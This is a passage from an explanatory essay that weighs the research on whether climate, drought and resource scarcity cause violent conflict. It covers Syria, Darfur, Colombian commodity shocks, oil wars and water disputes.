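The experts also ranked 16 possible drivers of conflict. They put low economic and social development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence at the top. Climate came fourteenth, and they judged its influence the most uncertain. They thought climate acts mainly through economic shocks and people's dependence on natural resources, which matter less for conflict overall, and has much less influence on the four main drivers. This helps explain why the statistical effects are small. However, they expected climate's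 role to grow. Assuming that societies stayed as they are now, they gave on average a 13 per cent chance that warming of about 2°C would substantially increase conflict risk, and a 26 per cent chance at about 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

Newer research on drought maps conflicts more precisely. Tyler Bagwell, Sylvia Dee and Frederi Viens assembled a record of more than 500 outbreaks of armed conflict between 1950 and 2023, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* (2026). Two students used news reports in several languages to find where each conflict began. The team then compared these locations with two recurring patterns of ocean temperature, including El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that brings drought to some regions and heavy rain to others. The risk of conflict was higher during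 El Niño than during its opposite, La Niña, but mainly in regions that El Niño made drier. They found no credible link in regions that it made wetter.

This is useful evidence for drought, because it compares dry and wet places during the same global event. However, among regions exposed to El Niño, the risk did not keep rising as exposure grew stronger. Both phases of the other pattern, the Indian Ocean Dipole, raised the risk in places whose weather depends on it, especially the Horn of Africa and parts of South-East Asia. The two phases often have opposite effects on local weather, so lack of rain is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dee suggests that rapid swings between them may themselves be disruptive.

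Two recent reviews draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Selby and colleagues call it thin and contradictory. Some rainfall studies link drought to conflict, some link heavy rain to it, and others find no link. They add that research on earlier centuries has tied violence to cold periods, and that a year's weather is a poor guide to a lasting change in climate. They find explanations based on scarcity particularly unconvincing.

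In *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, Xiaolan Xie and colleagues are more positive about the link. They see growing agreement that drought raises the risk of violence under certain conditions, such as a lack of wells and irrigation, dependence on farming, or discrimination against an ethnic group. They find the effect is generally stronger for communal violence and riots than for major civil wars. They too accept that the effect of temperature is often small and that other causes matter more.

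The reviews differ mainly in how they interpret the conflicting results. Selby and colleagues take them as a sign that there is no dependable effect, while Xie and colleagues take them as a sign that the effect depends on local circumstances. The second reading is possible, as in the village with the well, where a dry year was dangerous only when no council was sitting. But researchers who try enough combinations of circumstances will eventually find one in which drought appears to matter. The best protection is for separate studies to find the same condition, and Xie and colleagues report several studies in which ethnic divisions or exclusion made climate shocks more dangerous. But Miguel and colleagues had been surprised to find that income shocks were about as dangerous in ethnically diverse African countries as in others. These findings can both be true, since ethnic exclusion differs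 from diversity, but the results depend heavily on what researchers choose to measure.

### Whether researchers looked in the wrong places

Adams, Ide and colleagues raised another doubt in *Sampling bias in climate-conflict research* (2018). They reviewed the literature and found that researchers had concentrated on places that were convenient to study, which they called a streetlight effect. Studies of a few cases tended to pick places that had seen conflict rather than those most exposed to climate change. The literature might therefore overstate the link between climate and conflict. Gleditsch had made the same complaint about the Toronto case studies, but Adams and colleagues supported it with a count of what researchers had studied.

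Marc Levy soon answered in the same journal that sampling bias does not exaggerate claims about climate and conflict, and Hsiang and Burke disputed the paper's conclusion in a letter to *Nature*. Choosing violent places to study does not by itself create a false link between drought and violence. Suppose a researcher studies only villages that have had at least one deadly fight, and compares dry years with wet years in each. If drought makes no difference, the fights should be spread evenly between dry and wet years, however violent the villages are. But choosing these villages does make the average effect look larger than it would across all villages, because it leaves out those that stayed peaceful through every drought.

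Adams and colleagues' criticism therefore weakens case studies and claims about the world as a whole more than it weakens studies that follow many countries through good years and bad. Mach and colleagues partly agree, saying that research has focused on places where climate led to conflict and neglected those that coped or cooperated. They add that most statistical work covers only the years since 1945, when many new and weak states were emerging from colonial rule. Ide later co-wrote the more positive review with Xie, so at least one of the critics did not think that the bias accounted for the entire link.

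### A climate effect is not yet a scarcity effect

Even if heat and drought do lead to somewhat more violence, that would not show that people fight because resources are short. Most of these studies measure the weather and the violence but not what happens in between.

Heat can affect people's behavior directly. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel describe an experiment by Almås and colleagues (2019), who varied the temperature of laboratories in Nairobi and in Berkeley, California, while volunteers played games. In one game, players could destroy what others had. In Nairobi, people from politically disadvantaged ethnic groups behaved more destructively when the room was hot, even though nothing was scarcer than in the cool room. Xie and colleagues note that hot weather may also increase violence because people go out more and meet more often. Self-harm rises with temperature too, which competition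 over land or water would not explain.

Weather can also lead to violence by lowering incomes. A farmer whose crop has failed has less to lose by joining a rebel group, especially if it pays. Economists call this the opportunity-cost mechanism. Food and income have become scarcer, but the farmer need not be fighting over either, and the rebellion may be about who governs the country. If this is how drought leads to war, giving farmers work or cash should weaken the link, and some evidence from public employment and cash-transfer schemes suggests that it does. The claim about AI concerns two parties that want the same energy and hardware, so a finding that poor people are easier to recruit gives it little support.

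The state's income may matter as much as the farmer's. A government that collects less tax after a bad harvest may be unable to pay soldiers or repair roads, which gives rebels who were already willing to fight a better chance of success. Miguel and colleagues said that their results fitted both this explanation and the one about recruits, and that the two could work together. In both explanations, drought makes rebellion easier without changing its aims.

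Rain also affects tactics. Xie and colleagues report that it can increase the food available to rebels who live off the land, and that it helps cattle raiders by washing away their tracks and thickening the vegetation they hide in. *Identifying the impact of rainfall variability on conflicts at the monthly level* found no increase in conflict in dry months but less conflict in very wet ones, perhaps because flooded roads and poor visibility made fighting harder. A researcher who saw only that wet periods were more peaceful might conclude that plentiful water had removed a reason to fight, even if the rain had only kept fighters from moving.

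*Climate variability, food production shocks, and violent conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Buhaug, Benjaminsen and colleagues, 2015) tested the scarcity explanation by measuring harvests as well as weather, using about half a century of data. More rain generally meant more food, but food production had only a weak and inconsistent link with violence, even in the settings where there was most reason to expect one. Buhaug and colleagues concluded that politics and economic conditions explained far more than crop failure did. They allowed that food prices could still cause riots, since riots depend on what people in towns pay for food as well as on what local farmers grow. An earlier paper, *Climate Wars?* by Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug, examined where civil wars began within African countries. It found little sign that drought made them more likely, and it found that the political exclusion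 of local people predicted them better.

The best evidence of people fighting over a scarce resource comes from herders and farmers in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel summarise research by Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn on herders who move their animals with the seasons. When the rains fail on their usual pastures, the herders have to graze their animals on farmland while farmers are still using it, and violence becomes more likely. The effect was weaker where herders had more say in national government, so even here the lack of grass was only part of the cause.

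These studies are also about sudden shortages. Homer-Dixon was mainly concerned with soil, forests and water that decline over decades, and a dry year is a poor stand-in for that. Slow scarcity may be less dangerous than a drought because people have time to adapt, or more dangerous because a family that can borrow or sell animals to get through one bad year cannot do so every year. Research on yearly weather cannot show which effect is larger.

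## Syria and Darfur: can a drought be shown to have caused a war?

Averages across many countries don't show whether a particular war would have happened without a drought. People who think drought can determine whether a war happens usually cite Darfur and Syria. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, wrote in 2007 that the war in Darfur "began as an ecological crisis". In 2015 Barack Obama said that a drought related to climate change had helped fuel the early unrest in Syria. People disagree about whether, without drought, each war would have been unlikely, started later, or happened much as it did. Almost nobody thinks drought was the only cause of either war.

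### The Syrian drought

Syria's civil war grew out of protests in early 2011, about two years after a severe drought in the north-east. In the best-known account linking the two, *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*, Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015) argue that human-caused warming made the drought more likely, the drought ruined farms, farming families moved to the edges of the cities, and the extra pressure there contributed to the unrest.

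In *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017), Selby, Dahi and colleagues examined each step and found the evidence poor. They also complained that the claim kept changing, because Kelley and colleagues called the drought a catalyst, perhaps a primary or substantial factor, and something that "contributed". Calling it the primary factor implies that Syria would probably have stayed at peace without it, whereas no evidence could refute the claim that it contributed by some unknown amount. Jan Selby later led the sceptical 2024 review described earlier.

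Kelley and colleagues estimated that warming had made a drought this long and severe more than twice as likely. They relied on a drying trend since 1931 that agreed with climate models. But their rainfall data covered all or part of 14 other countries as well as Syria. Selby and colleagues found a statistically significant drying trend at only five of the 25 weather stations, one of them in Syria. Before 1999 there was little or no trend. Kelley and colleagues replied that the recent drying was outside the range of natural variation.

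Both sides agree that the drought was severe. In the winter of 2007–08, the north-eastern town of Qamishli got a quarter of its usual rain and Deir ez-Zor got an eighth. However, Aleppo, Homs and Damascus had more rain than usual over the three drought years, and by 2009–10 rainfall in the north-east was near or above average. Peter Gleick, a water researcher who had also linked the drought to the war, objected that rainfall is too narrow a measure, because heat, soil moisture and groundwater affect crops too.

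Whether warming contributed to the drought matters for climate policy, but it has little bearing on whether scarcity causes war, because a natural drought dries out fields just as much.

### Failed harvests and failed policies

Kelley and colleagues wrote that farming collapsed in Hasakah, the north-eastern province central to the dispute. Selby and colleagues accept that the drought did real harm there, but they point to other shocks in the same years. As President Bashar al-Assad's government moved Syria towards a market economy, it removed fuel subsidies in May 2008, and fuel prices rose by 342 per cent overnight. A year later it removed fertiliser subsidies, and fertiliser prices rose by 200 to 450 per cent. A 2007 law let landowners evict tenants immediately. A harsh late frost also hit in 2008, and the US embassy considered it the main reason for Hasakah's poor wheat harvest that year.

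Selby and colleagues conclude that the loss of subsidies probably hurt farmers more than the drought did. They argue that most of Hasakah's wheat grew on irrigated land, so it did not depend heavily on rain. This treats the two causes as too separate, because farmers who irrigate from wells have to pump more water when the rain fails, so expensive fuel hurts them most in a dry year. Without detailed farm accounts, nobody can say how much of the loss each caused.

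Eklund (2026), in *Drylands as frontlines of adaptation*, describes how Syria expanded irrigation from the 1970s under Hafez al-Assad, Bashar's father, and became a grain exporter while its groundwater fell. Selby argued in a later paper that the state had created this scarcity. That is a good reason to blame the government, but it does not show that scarcity was unimportant. Homer-Dixon would count a depleted aquifer as supply-induced scarcity regardless of who depleted it.

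The evidence against a lasting collapse is better. Lina Eklund and others used satellite images to track Syrian cropland from 2000 to 2016. *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2010, the year before the uprising, farmers had replanted nearly all the land left fallow in the drought. The images cannot show whether the people who had left came back or someone else was using their land.

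### How many people moved

Many articles about Syria say that the drought displaced 1.5 million people. Selby and colleagues traced this number to a short news report that quoted one Syrian official. They suspect that the official meant the number of people the drought had affected, which the UN put at 1.3 million. The main figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
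| 1.5 million people | Displacement by the drought, according to Kelley and colleagues |
| 1.3 million people | Everyone the drought affected, including those who stayed (UN) |
| 40,000–60,000 families, or roughly 200,000–500,000 people | Migration because of the drought (UN, from Syrian government figures) |
| 600,000 people | A higher estimate of migration by a UN special rapporteur |
| 135,000 people a year | Ordinary movement from the countryside to cities in 2000–05, before the drought |

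The UN's family figure is the most widely used, and even the special rapporteur's is far below 1.5 million. Some of these families would have moved anyway. Selby and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that the additional migration made up 4 to 12 per cent of the growth of Syria's cities from 2003 to 2010, while Kelley and colleagues had implied about half. About 1.5 million refugees from Iraq also arrived in this period. A small national share could still have been a heavy burden on particular towns, but nobody has good counts for them.

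Research on the migration has produced mixed results. For *Syrian farmers in the midst of drought and conflict* (2023), Dinc and Eklund surveyed 82 former Syrian farmers in Turkey and interviewed 16 in depth. Few had moved during the worst of the drought, and most gave money problems or jobs elsewhere as their main reasons. But the sample included only people who had ended up in Turkey, so it could easily miss families who moved to a Syrian city in 2008 and stayed. The political scientist Konstantin Ash used satellite images of lights at night to estimate where population had fallen, and found that districts with more fallow land and those with harsher weather both lost population, although the weather did not directly predict how much land lay fallow.

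### From migration to protest

The last step has the least support. Kelley and colleagues gave it two paragraphs and quoted one displaced farmer. Selby and colleagues looked at where the unrest began and what the protesters wanted. The first protest of 2011 was in central Damascus on 17 February, after a police officer assaulted a shop owner's son. Mass protests began in mid-March in Dara'a, a southern town where rainfall had been close to average. Security forces then attacked the protesters more violently than Syria had yet seen that year, which brought more people onto the streets.

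Local leaders in Dara'a presented the government with 13 demands, including political freedoms, the removal of the governor and cheaper fuel, but did not mention drought or migrants. Christiane Fröhlich, one of Selby's co-authors, conducted 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan. She heard in only one of them that migrants from the north-east had taken part in the early unrest. Other interviewees said that the migrants kept out of politics and went home when the trouble started.

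Gleick criticised Fröhlich for interviewing too few people and questioned how she had chosen them. The interviews are still better evidence of the migrants' behaviour than one farmer's testimony. The protesters' demands are less informative, because migrants can raise rents and lower wages without joining a protest, and residents angry about rents and wages may blame the government. Selby and colleagues reply that if migration had mattered much, somebody would have asked for the migrants to leave or for help in supporting them.

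Ash and Obradovich (2020) tested the indirect effect statistically in *Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset*. They compared districts within Syria, using night-time lights to estimate changes in population. Lights dimmed in places under climatic stress, which suggests that people left. Protests were more likely in districts the drought had hit less severely. Among Sunni Arab areas, protests were more likely where lights had brightened between 2005 and 2010. Ash and Obradovich concluded that migrants had added to grievances where they settled.

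This is the best evidence for a link, and it explains how a drought in the north-east could affect a town with normal rain. But brighter lights do not show where newcomers came from, and the newcomers could be Iraqi refugees or ordinary rural migrants. A town can also grow brighter because it is getting richer. Across all districts, the link between lights and protest disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The study also measured protest rather than civil war.

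*The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* nevertheless cites this study and Dinc and Eklund's survey as evidence that low rainfall was one driver of the Syrian conflict, though presumably not among the most important. The survey gives that conclusion little support, since Dinc and Eklund found that farmers had ways of coping with drought and had abandoned less land than the popular account implies. Eklund now calls the evidence for the main steps inconclusive and thinks resource management and support for rural people mattered more than drought. This summary is reasonable, although Eklund co-wrote several of the studies it is based on.

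### Syria without the drought

The evidence does not show that Syria would probably have avoided war if the rains had not failed. Revolts had already begun in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, the first Syrian protests were about police abuse, and the government's violence helped turn protest into rebellion. None of these depended on the drought in Hasakah. The revolts elsewhere also explain the timing better than a drought that had ended two years earlier, so there is little reason to think normal rain would have delayed the war for long.

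The best-supported answer is that much the same war would have happened without the drought. The drought may have made protests larger in some towns, and nobody has ruled out that this mattered. Even a perfect history of the war could leave the size of the drought's effect uncertain, because the drought, the subsidy cuts and the empty wells all affected the same families at about the same time.

Some researchers also argue that droughts in China and Russia hurt harvests, which raised wheat prices and helped cause the Arab uprisings, including Syria's. Selby and colleagues did not examine this theory, so their criticisms do not refute it. According to Pacific Standard's *A New Report Links Climate Change, the Arab Spring, and Mass Migration*, a study of 157 countries from 2006 to 2015 found no general pattern of climate causing conflict that then drove people across borders. It did find this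 pattern in the Arab Spring countries between 2010 and 2012. But those uprisings inspired one another, so they are closer to a single case than to several independent ones.

### Darfur

Darfur, in western Sudan, lies on the southern edge of the Sahara. According to the environmental account of its war, the desert spread, and herders moved south with their animals and fought farmers over the remaining pasture and water. Some writers have called the fighting of 2003 to 2005 the first climate war.

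Selby and colleagues cite research by Michael Kevane and Leslie Gray, who found that the war in Darfur did not start during a drought or directly after one. Rainfall had dropped around the early 1970s and then stayed at roughly the same lower level for three decades. Selby and colleagues add that there is no solid evidence that human emissions caused the long drought in the Sahel, and that emissions may even have had the opposite effect.

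Slow damage could still have mattered, because herders had decades to move south. But the rules about land also changed in those decades. Customary law gave many of Darfur's ethnic groups a recognised territory, but many camel-herding groups in the north had none. In the early 1970s Sudan's government claimed unregistered land for the state and abolished the official powers of the chiefs who had allocated land and settled disputes. National farm policy also favoured large mechanised farms over small ones. By the time more herders needed to use farmers' land, the old way of agreeing on terms had weakened.

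The war began when rebels attacked government forces, accusing the government of neglecting Darfur. The government armed militias, known as the Janjaweed, and recruited many of their fighters from Arab herding groups. The militias and the army then destroyed farming villages. Selby and colleagues therefore regard the war as essentially a counter-insurgency campaign and say that Ban's description misrepresented its causes. Scarcity may help explain why landless herders were willing to join the militias, but it does not explain why the government armed them.

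Alexander De Juan's 2015 study of violence within Darfur complicates both accounts. De Juan linked the violence to migration into areas with better water and vegetation, where newcomers and residents competed for land. On this account, scarcity drove people to move, and the danger was greatest where they arrived. The study compares places inside a region already at war, so it can help explain where the violence was worst, but it can't show whether the war would have happened in a wetter Darfur.

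There was no drought just before the war in Darfur, so the relevant question is what would have happened if the rains had not declined in the 1970s. Fewer herders might have moved south, local clashes might have been rarer, and the government might have found it harder to recruit militias. But the rebels would still have had complaints about the government, which could still have chosen to use militias against them. The evidence therefore does not show that war would have been unlikely, though it leaves open whether the war would have come later or killed fewer people. Scarcity could have played a larger role in Darfur than the evidence suggests it did in Syria.

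### Migration as a link in other conflicts

Both stories rely on migration to carry the effects of shortage from one place to another. Homer-Dixon had found more support for conflict through migration than for wars between states over renewable resources. *A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict* (Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) covered 20 statistical studies and found that climate-related migration had no general effect on conflict in either direction.

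When people moved to adapt to a changing climate, armed conflict and unrest sometimes increased where they settled, but only under particular environmental, social or political conditions. Armed conflict could also decrease in the places they left, because migration gave people a way out of hardship. A study of destinations alone would miss this decrease. When floods or storms forced people to flee, the evidence linked their displacement more to continuing violence than to new wars.

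Twenty studies, many of them about Africa, are too few to identify the dangerous conditions with confidence. Merschroth and colleagues also found little research on people who stay put, a serious gap because drought can leave a family too poor to move. Angermayr and colleagues cite research suggesting that climate stress may increase short-distance moves while reducing long-distance ones. A severe shortage may therefore send fewer people to distant cities than a mild one would, and the worst hardship may remain in villages that migration studies don't cover.

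## Valuable resources, oil wars and water wars

Researchers who studied Syria and Darfur looked for violence where resources were scarce. But civil wars have also lasted for years in places rich in valuable resources, such as Angola's oil regions and Sierra Leone's diamond districts. If armed groups fight to seize valuable resources, discovering oil could be as dangerous as a drought.

Economists contrast the opportunity-cost mechanism, in which lost income makes people easier to recruit, with the rapacity mechanism, in which violence rises because there is more to gain by seizing something valuable. Suppose a coffee picker earns $10 a day and a militia offers recruits $8, so the picker stays on the farm. If the price of coffee falls and the wage drops to $6, the militia pays better. Oil wells employ few people, so a higher oil price hardly changes local wages, but it does bring the local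 government more royalties. A militia that extorts some of that money can afford to offer $12. A fall in the coffee price and a rise in the oil price can therefore both give the picker a reason to join.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), Dube and Vargas tested both mechanisms in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were at war. They counted guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and war deaths in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Changes in world prices have little to do with any one municipality, so they work as a natural experiment. When the price of coffee falls, violence should rise more in municipalities that grow a lot of coffee than in those that grow none. Dube and Vargas compared each municipality only with itself over time. Because the war itself may have affected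 where farmers planted coffee, they used rainfall and temperature to predict how much each municipality would grow.

Their estimates compare the average producing municipality with places that did not produce the commodity:

| Change in world price | Change in violence |
|---|---|
| Coffee down 68%, 1997–2003 | 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes, 14% more deaths |
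| Oil up 137%, 1998–2005 | 14% more paramilitary attacks |

The steps linking prices to violence also fitted the explanation. Wages and working hours fell more in coffee areas. In oil areas, municipal revenue rose, and so did kidnappings of politicians and other leaders. Higher prices for coal and gold also went with more violence, while higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco went with less. Satellite data showed no extra planting of coca, the raw material of cocaine, in coffee areas. This counts against the rival explanation that ruined coffee farmers had switched to coca and that the drug trade brought the violence.

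Neither result involves a shortage of the commodity. Coffee prices fell because other countries were supplying more, so violence rose during a worldwide glut, and the fighters were not trying to capture coffee. The oil result is closer to a fight over a prize, but it covers only paramilitary attacks. Comparing municipalities also shows where violence increased, but not necessarily how much it increased in total. A higher oil price could, for example, draw paramilitaries from poor towns to oil towns without increasing total violence.

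The same pattern appears outside Colombia. Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin combined 46 natural experiments in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2021). On average, price changes had no effect on civil conflict, but the effect depended on the commodity. Higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig by hand increased it. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman had earlier found that export prices did not affect whether new civil conflicts began, even in high-risk countries. Colombia's war was also decades old when coffee prices fell, so these mechanisms may do more to intensify wars than to start them.

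### What makes a resource easy to seize

Researchers call a resource lootable if armed groups can easily take it and profit from it. It helps if the value is concentrated in a small volume or area, if the goods are portable and easy to sell, and if the owner has trouble defending them. Diamonds from river gravel, oil and farmland differ on all of these:

| | River diamonds | Oil | Farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
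| Concentrated | Very valuable by weight, but scattered over a wide area | At wells, pipelines and ports | Spread thinly |
| Portable | In a pocket | By pipeline, truck or tanker | Only the harvest |
| Saleable | Easy to smuggle | Needs a buyer who will risk handling stolen oil | Buyers want a secure title |
| Hard to defend | Yes | Pipelines more than offshore platforms | Depends on who lives there |

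During Sierra Leone's civil war (1991–2002), rebels could make money from diamonds with shovels, sieves and forced labour. Botswana also has rich diamond deposits, but most of them lie in deep volcanic rock that only large industrial mines can reach, and a company can fence off a mine. Botswana has been peaceful since independence, but it has also been well governed, so the type of deposit doesn't fully explain the peace.

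Whether a resource helps rebels depends partly on how geographically concentrated it is. Rebels can profit from diamonds scattered along rivers because no army can guard every riverbank. A single large mine or oil terminal favors whichever side has the stronger army, though rebels who cannot run an oil field can still profit by threatening a pipeline or kidnapping engineers.

How easy a resource is to seize depends on who is trying to seize it as well as on what it is. Farmland is a poor target for a militia, because most of its value comes from months of work, and a militia that drives the farmers away loses the harvest. It is a better target for a government, which can change the law, issue new titles and use the police to keep the old owners out, as Mauritania's rulers did along the Senegal River.

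### The resource curse

The resource curse is the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth, worse government and more conflict than we would otherwise expect. One explanation is that these resources give rebels something to loot. Another is that a government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens and less reason to serve them, which leaves it corrupt and weak. A booming oil industry can also cause what economists call Dutch disease, in which it draws workers and investment away from other industries and pushes up the exchange rate, making the country's other exports harder to sell.

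Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler made the loot explanation famous in the late 1990s. They measured a country's resources by its exports of raw materials as a share of its economy. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte objected in 2008 that war can raise this share. For example, if a country exports $2 billion of minerals and produces $8 billion of everything else, the share is 20 per cent. If a war then halves everything else while the mines keep working, the share rises to 33 per cent, even though the country has no more minerals than before. When Brunnschweiler and Bulte measured the stock of resources instead, the link with conflict disappeared.

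*Natural Resources and Conflict*, a meta-analysis by Paola Vesco and colleagues, combines 922 estimates from 41 studies of how resource abundance and scarcity relate to violence within countries. Abundant minerals and drugs were associated with more conflict in every version of the analysis. Scarce land and vegetation were also associated with more conflict, as Homer-Dixon would expect, but scarce water was associated with less. Vesco and colleagues suggest that people may need water too badly to fight when it is short. Another possibility is that a dry year leaves them without the means to fight, which would fit the research on Kenyan cattle raids that found more raids in wetter years.

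These averages are weaker evidence than they look. Vesco and colleagues averaged t-statistics, each of which is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if its t-statistic is about two or more. The mean was 1.24 for abundance and 0.89 for scarcity, so a typical estimate of either kind was hard to distinguish from zero. T-statistics also grow with sample size, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. Only 84 of the 922 estimates were about scarcity, and there were too few studies to test whether mineral scarcity affects conflict.

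The meta-analysis also found signs that journals had favoured statistically significant results. With a full set of controls, it found no clear effect of resource abundance in general on conflict, though the effect of minerals and drugs remained. Studies that measured the stock of a resource tended to find weaker links, which supports Brunnschweiler and Bulte. The resource curse can therefore be defended for particular goods that armed groups can sell, but it is much less certain that natural wealth in general makes a country violent.

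### Do states fight wars for oil?

Oil is valuable enough that a government might go to war for it, and most of the twentieth-century resource conflicts on Homer-Dixon's list involved oil or minerals. The political scientist Emily Meierding thinks such lists are misleading. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2021), she argues that countries do not launch major wars to acquire oil, because the difficulties of taking it by force outweigh the benefits. *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab* (Meierding 2026) describes four of these difficulties. The invasion may wreck the wells. Local people may resist the occupation or sabotage the pipelines. Other countries may impose sanctions or send troops. And oil companies may refuse to invest when they don't know who will be in charge in ten years. These problems arise mostly after the invader has won, so even an oil field that is easy to capture may not be worth capturing.

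Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, agrees that people exaggerate the threat of wars for possession of oil. Yet his *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests* (2013) calls oil a leading cause of war and links it to between a quarter and a half of all wars between states since 1973. Both claims can be true because he counts eight ways oil can lead to war, and seizing reserves is only one of them. Others include oil money that pays for insurgents abroad, clashes over shipping lanes, and oil revenue that protects an aggressive ruler from opposition at home. Any one of these is enough for a war to be counted, so his figure shows how often oil was involved but is little guide to how often it was decisive. Dag Harald Claes, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, makes a similar distinction in forskning.no's *Olje er sjelden årsaken til krig* (2026). He says hardly any wars start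 because of oil, but governments often use it as a weapon, as Arab exporters did in their 1973 embargo and Iran did when it recently closed the Strait of Hormuz.

Colgan's best-known claim is about oil exporters as attackers. He defines a petrostate as a country whose net oil exports are worth at least 10 per cent of its economy. According to the Wilson Center's *Petro-Aggression*, he found that petrostates were twice as likely as other countries to engage in conflict between states. The danger was greatest among petrostates with revolutionary governments.

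Jang and Smith (2021), in *Pax Petrolica?*, reply that this last result comes from a single war, between Iran and Iraq, and that the data as a whole fit an oil peace better. Colgan (2021), in *Oil and War*, explains that Jang and Smith gave the war's 18 country-years, nine for each side, a separate term in the statistical model, so that those years no longer affected the main estimate. Revolutionary petrostates then stopped looking significantly more aggressive. This is a harsh test, because it leaves out the most important example of a rare phenomenon. But the 18 observations are all of one event, and a pattern that depends on one event is not a good basis for predictions about other countries.

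De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011), in *Oil, Blood, and Strategy*, explain how a valuable resource such as oil could make its owners both safer and more aggressive. In their theory, powerful importers protect petrostates because importers and exporters both lose if a war interrupts supply. A protected government can then take more risks abroad. This is the reverse of the usual idea of an oil war, in which a state is attacked for its oil.

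Geography complicates Meierding's case. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner measured how far oil fields lie from national borders. Since the Second World War, conflict between neighbours has been more likely when one of them had oil, and more likely still when the oil was close to the border. When both had oil, the risk was higher if one country's fields were much closer to the border than the other's. These findings are good evidence that access matters as well as value, since an army that wants an oil field just across the border has little territory to conquer and hold. Colgan similarly expects attempts to seize oil to be most likely at sea or in empty territory, where there is no hostile population to govern. The findings are compatible with Meierding's argument because Caselli and colleagues counted armed clashes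 that stopped short of war, and a border clash is much less demanding than a conquest.

In January 2026 American commandos seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Donald Trump named oil as a leading motive. The US government then said it would control the country's oil sales indefinitely, as Hill, Iversen and Hart (2026) report in *Oil, Power, and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela*. By September it had acquired a majority stake in a Venezuelan oil company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond 'Drill, Baby, Drill'*. Meierding concedes that oil was one motive, but she lists several others and suspects the raid will prove an outlier. She notes that it was designed to avoid damaging the oil industry and that no American troops stayed to occupy the country. She thinks the government underestimated the cost of restoring Venezuela's former output, which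 would be about $100 billion over ten years.

The raid weakens the claim that modern states do not use force for oil, though it was far smaller than the major wars her theory is about. It does not support the scarcity theory, because the United States was the world's largest oil producer and oil was cheap.

### Kuwait in 1990 and Japan in 1941

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 looks like the clearest oil war of modern times. Iraq had enormous debts from its war with Iran. Oil prices fell in the first half of 1990, and Saddam Hussein accused Kuwait of pumping more than its agreed quota and of stealing oil from a field that crossed the border. Kuwait was small, rich and badly defended, and its main fields were within easy reach of the Iraqi army.

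Iraq was short of money, not oil, when it invaded Kuwait. It owned roughly a tenth of the world's known oil reserves, about as much as Kuwait did. Taking Kuwait promised new revenue, relief from a creditor and more influence over the oil price. Meierding counts the invasion among the wars that had motives other than oil, and Saddam does seem to have believed that the United States and its Gulf partners were trying to bring him down. But his grievances against Kuwait were largely about oil revenue, so oil looks like a necessary part of the explanation, even if fear for his regime also contributed.

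Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days but could not profit from it. The United Nations imposed a trade embargo within the week, so Iraq could not legally sell the oil. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991, and the retreating troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The oil's value and ease of capture predict the invasion well, and Meierding's four costs predict its outcome.

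Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is better evidence that scarcity causes conflict. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off Japan's oil. Japan had perhaps two years of reserves. Its leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering.

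Without the embargo, Japan would probably not have attacked when it did, so shortage can reasonably be called a cause of this war. But other governments had imposed the shortage in response to Japan's conquests, and Japan could have ended it by giving some of them up. Its leaders preferred a war they knew they might lose. They wanted the oil mainly to go on fighting, which is why Meierding denies that the wider war was about oil. As in Kuwait, capturing the wells was easier than using them. Japan captured the fields early in 1942, but American submarines later sank so many tankers that hardly any of the oil was reaching Japan by 1945.

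### Why states rarely fight over water

States almost never go to war over water, even though people need it more than oil. *Water, war, and peace* (Gleick, 2026) dates the first recorded water war to about 2500 BCE, when the Mesopotamian cities of Umma and Lagash began a century of conflict over irrigation. There are few clear examples since. *International waters* (Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano, 2003) covers 1,831 dealings between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. About two-thirds were cooperative. Only 37 involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and its neighbours.

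Water lacks most of the features that make a resource easy to seize. It is heavy and cheap, so nobody can profitably carry away enough to supply a farming region. To secure a river by force, a downstream country would have to occupy the land upstream and stay there.

Treaties let governments divide a resource without the losses of a war. Countries signed 157 water treaties in the period that Wolf and colleagues studied. India and Pakistan divided the rivers of the Indus basin by treaty in 1960, and the agreement survived their wars of 1965 and 1971. India suspended its participation in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. It used the treaty to put pressure on Pakistan, much as exporters have used oil, in a crisis that water had not caused.

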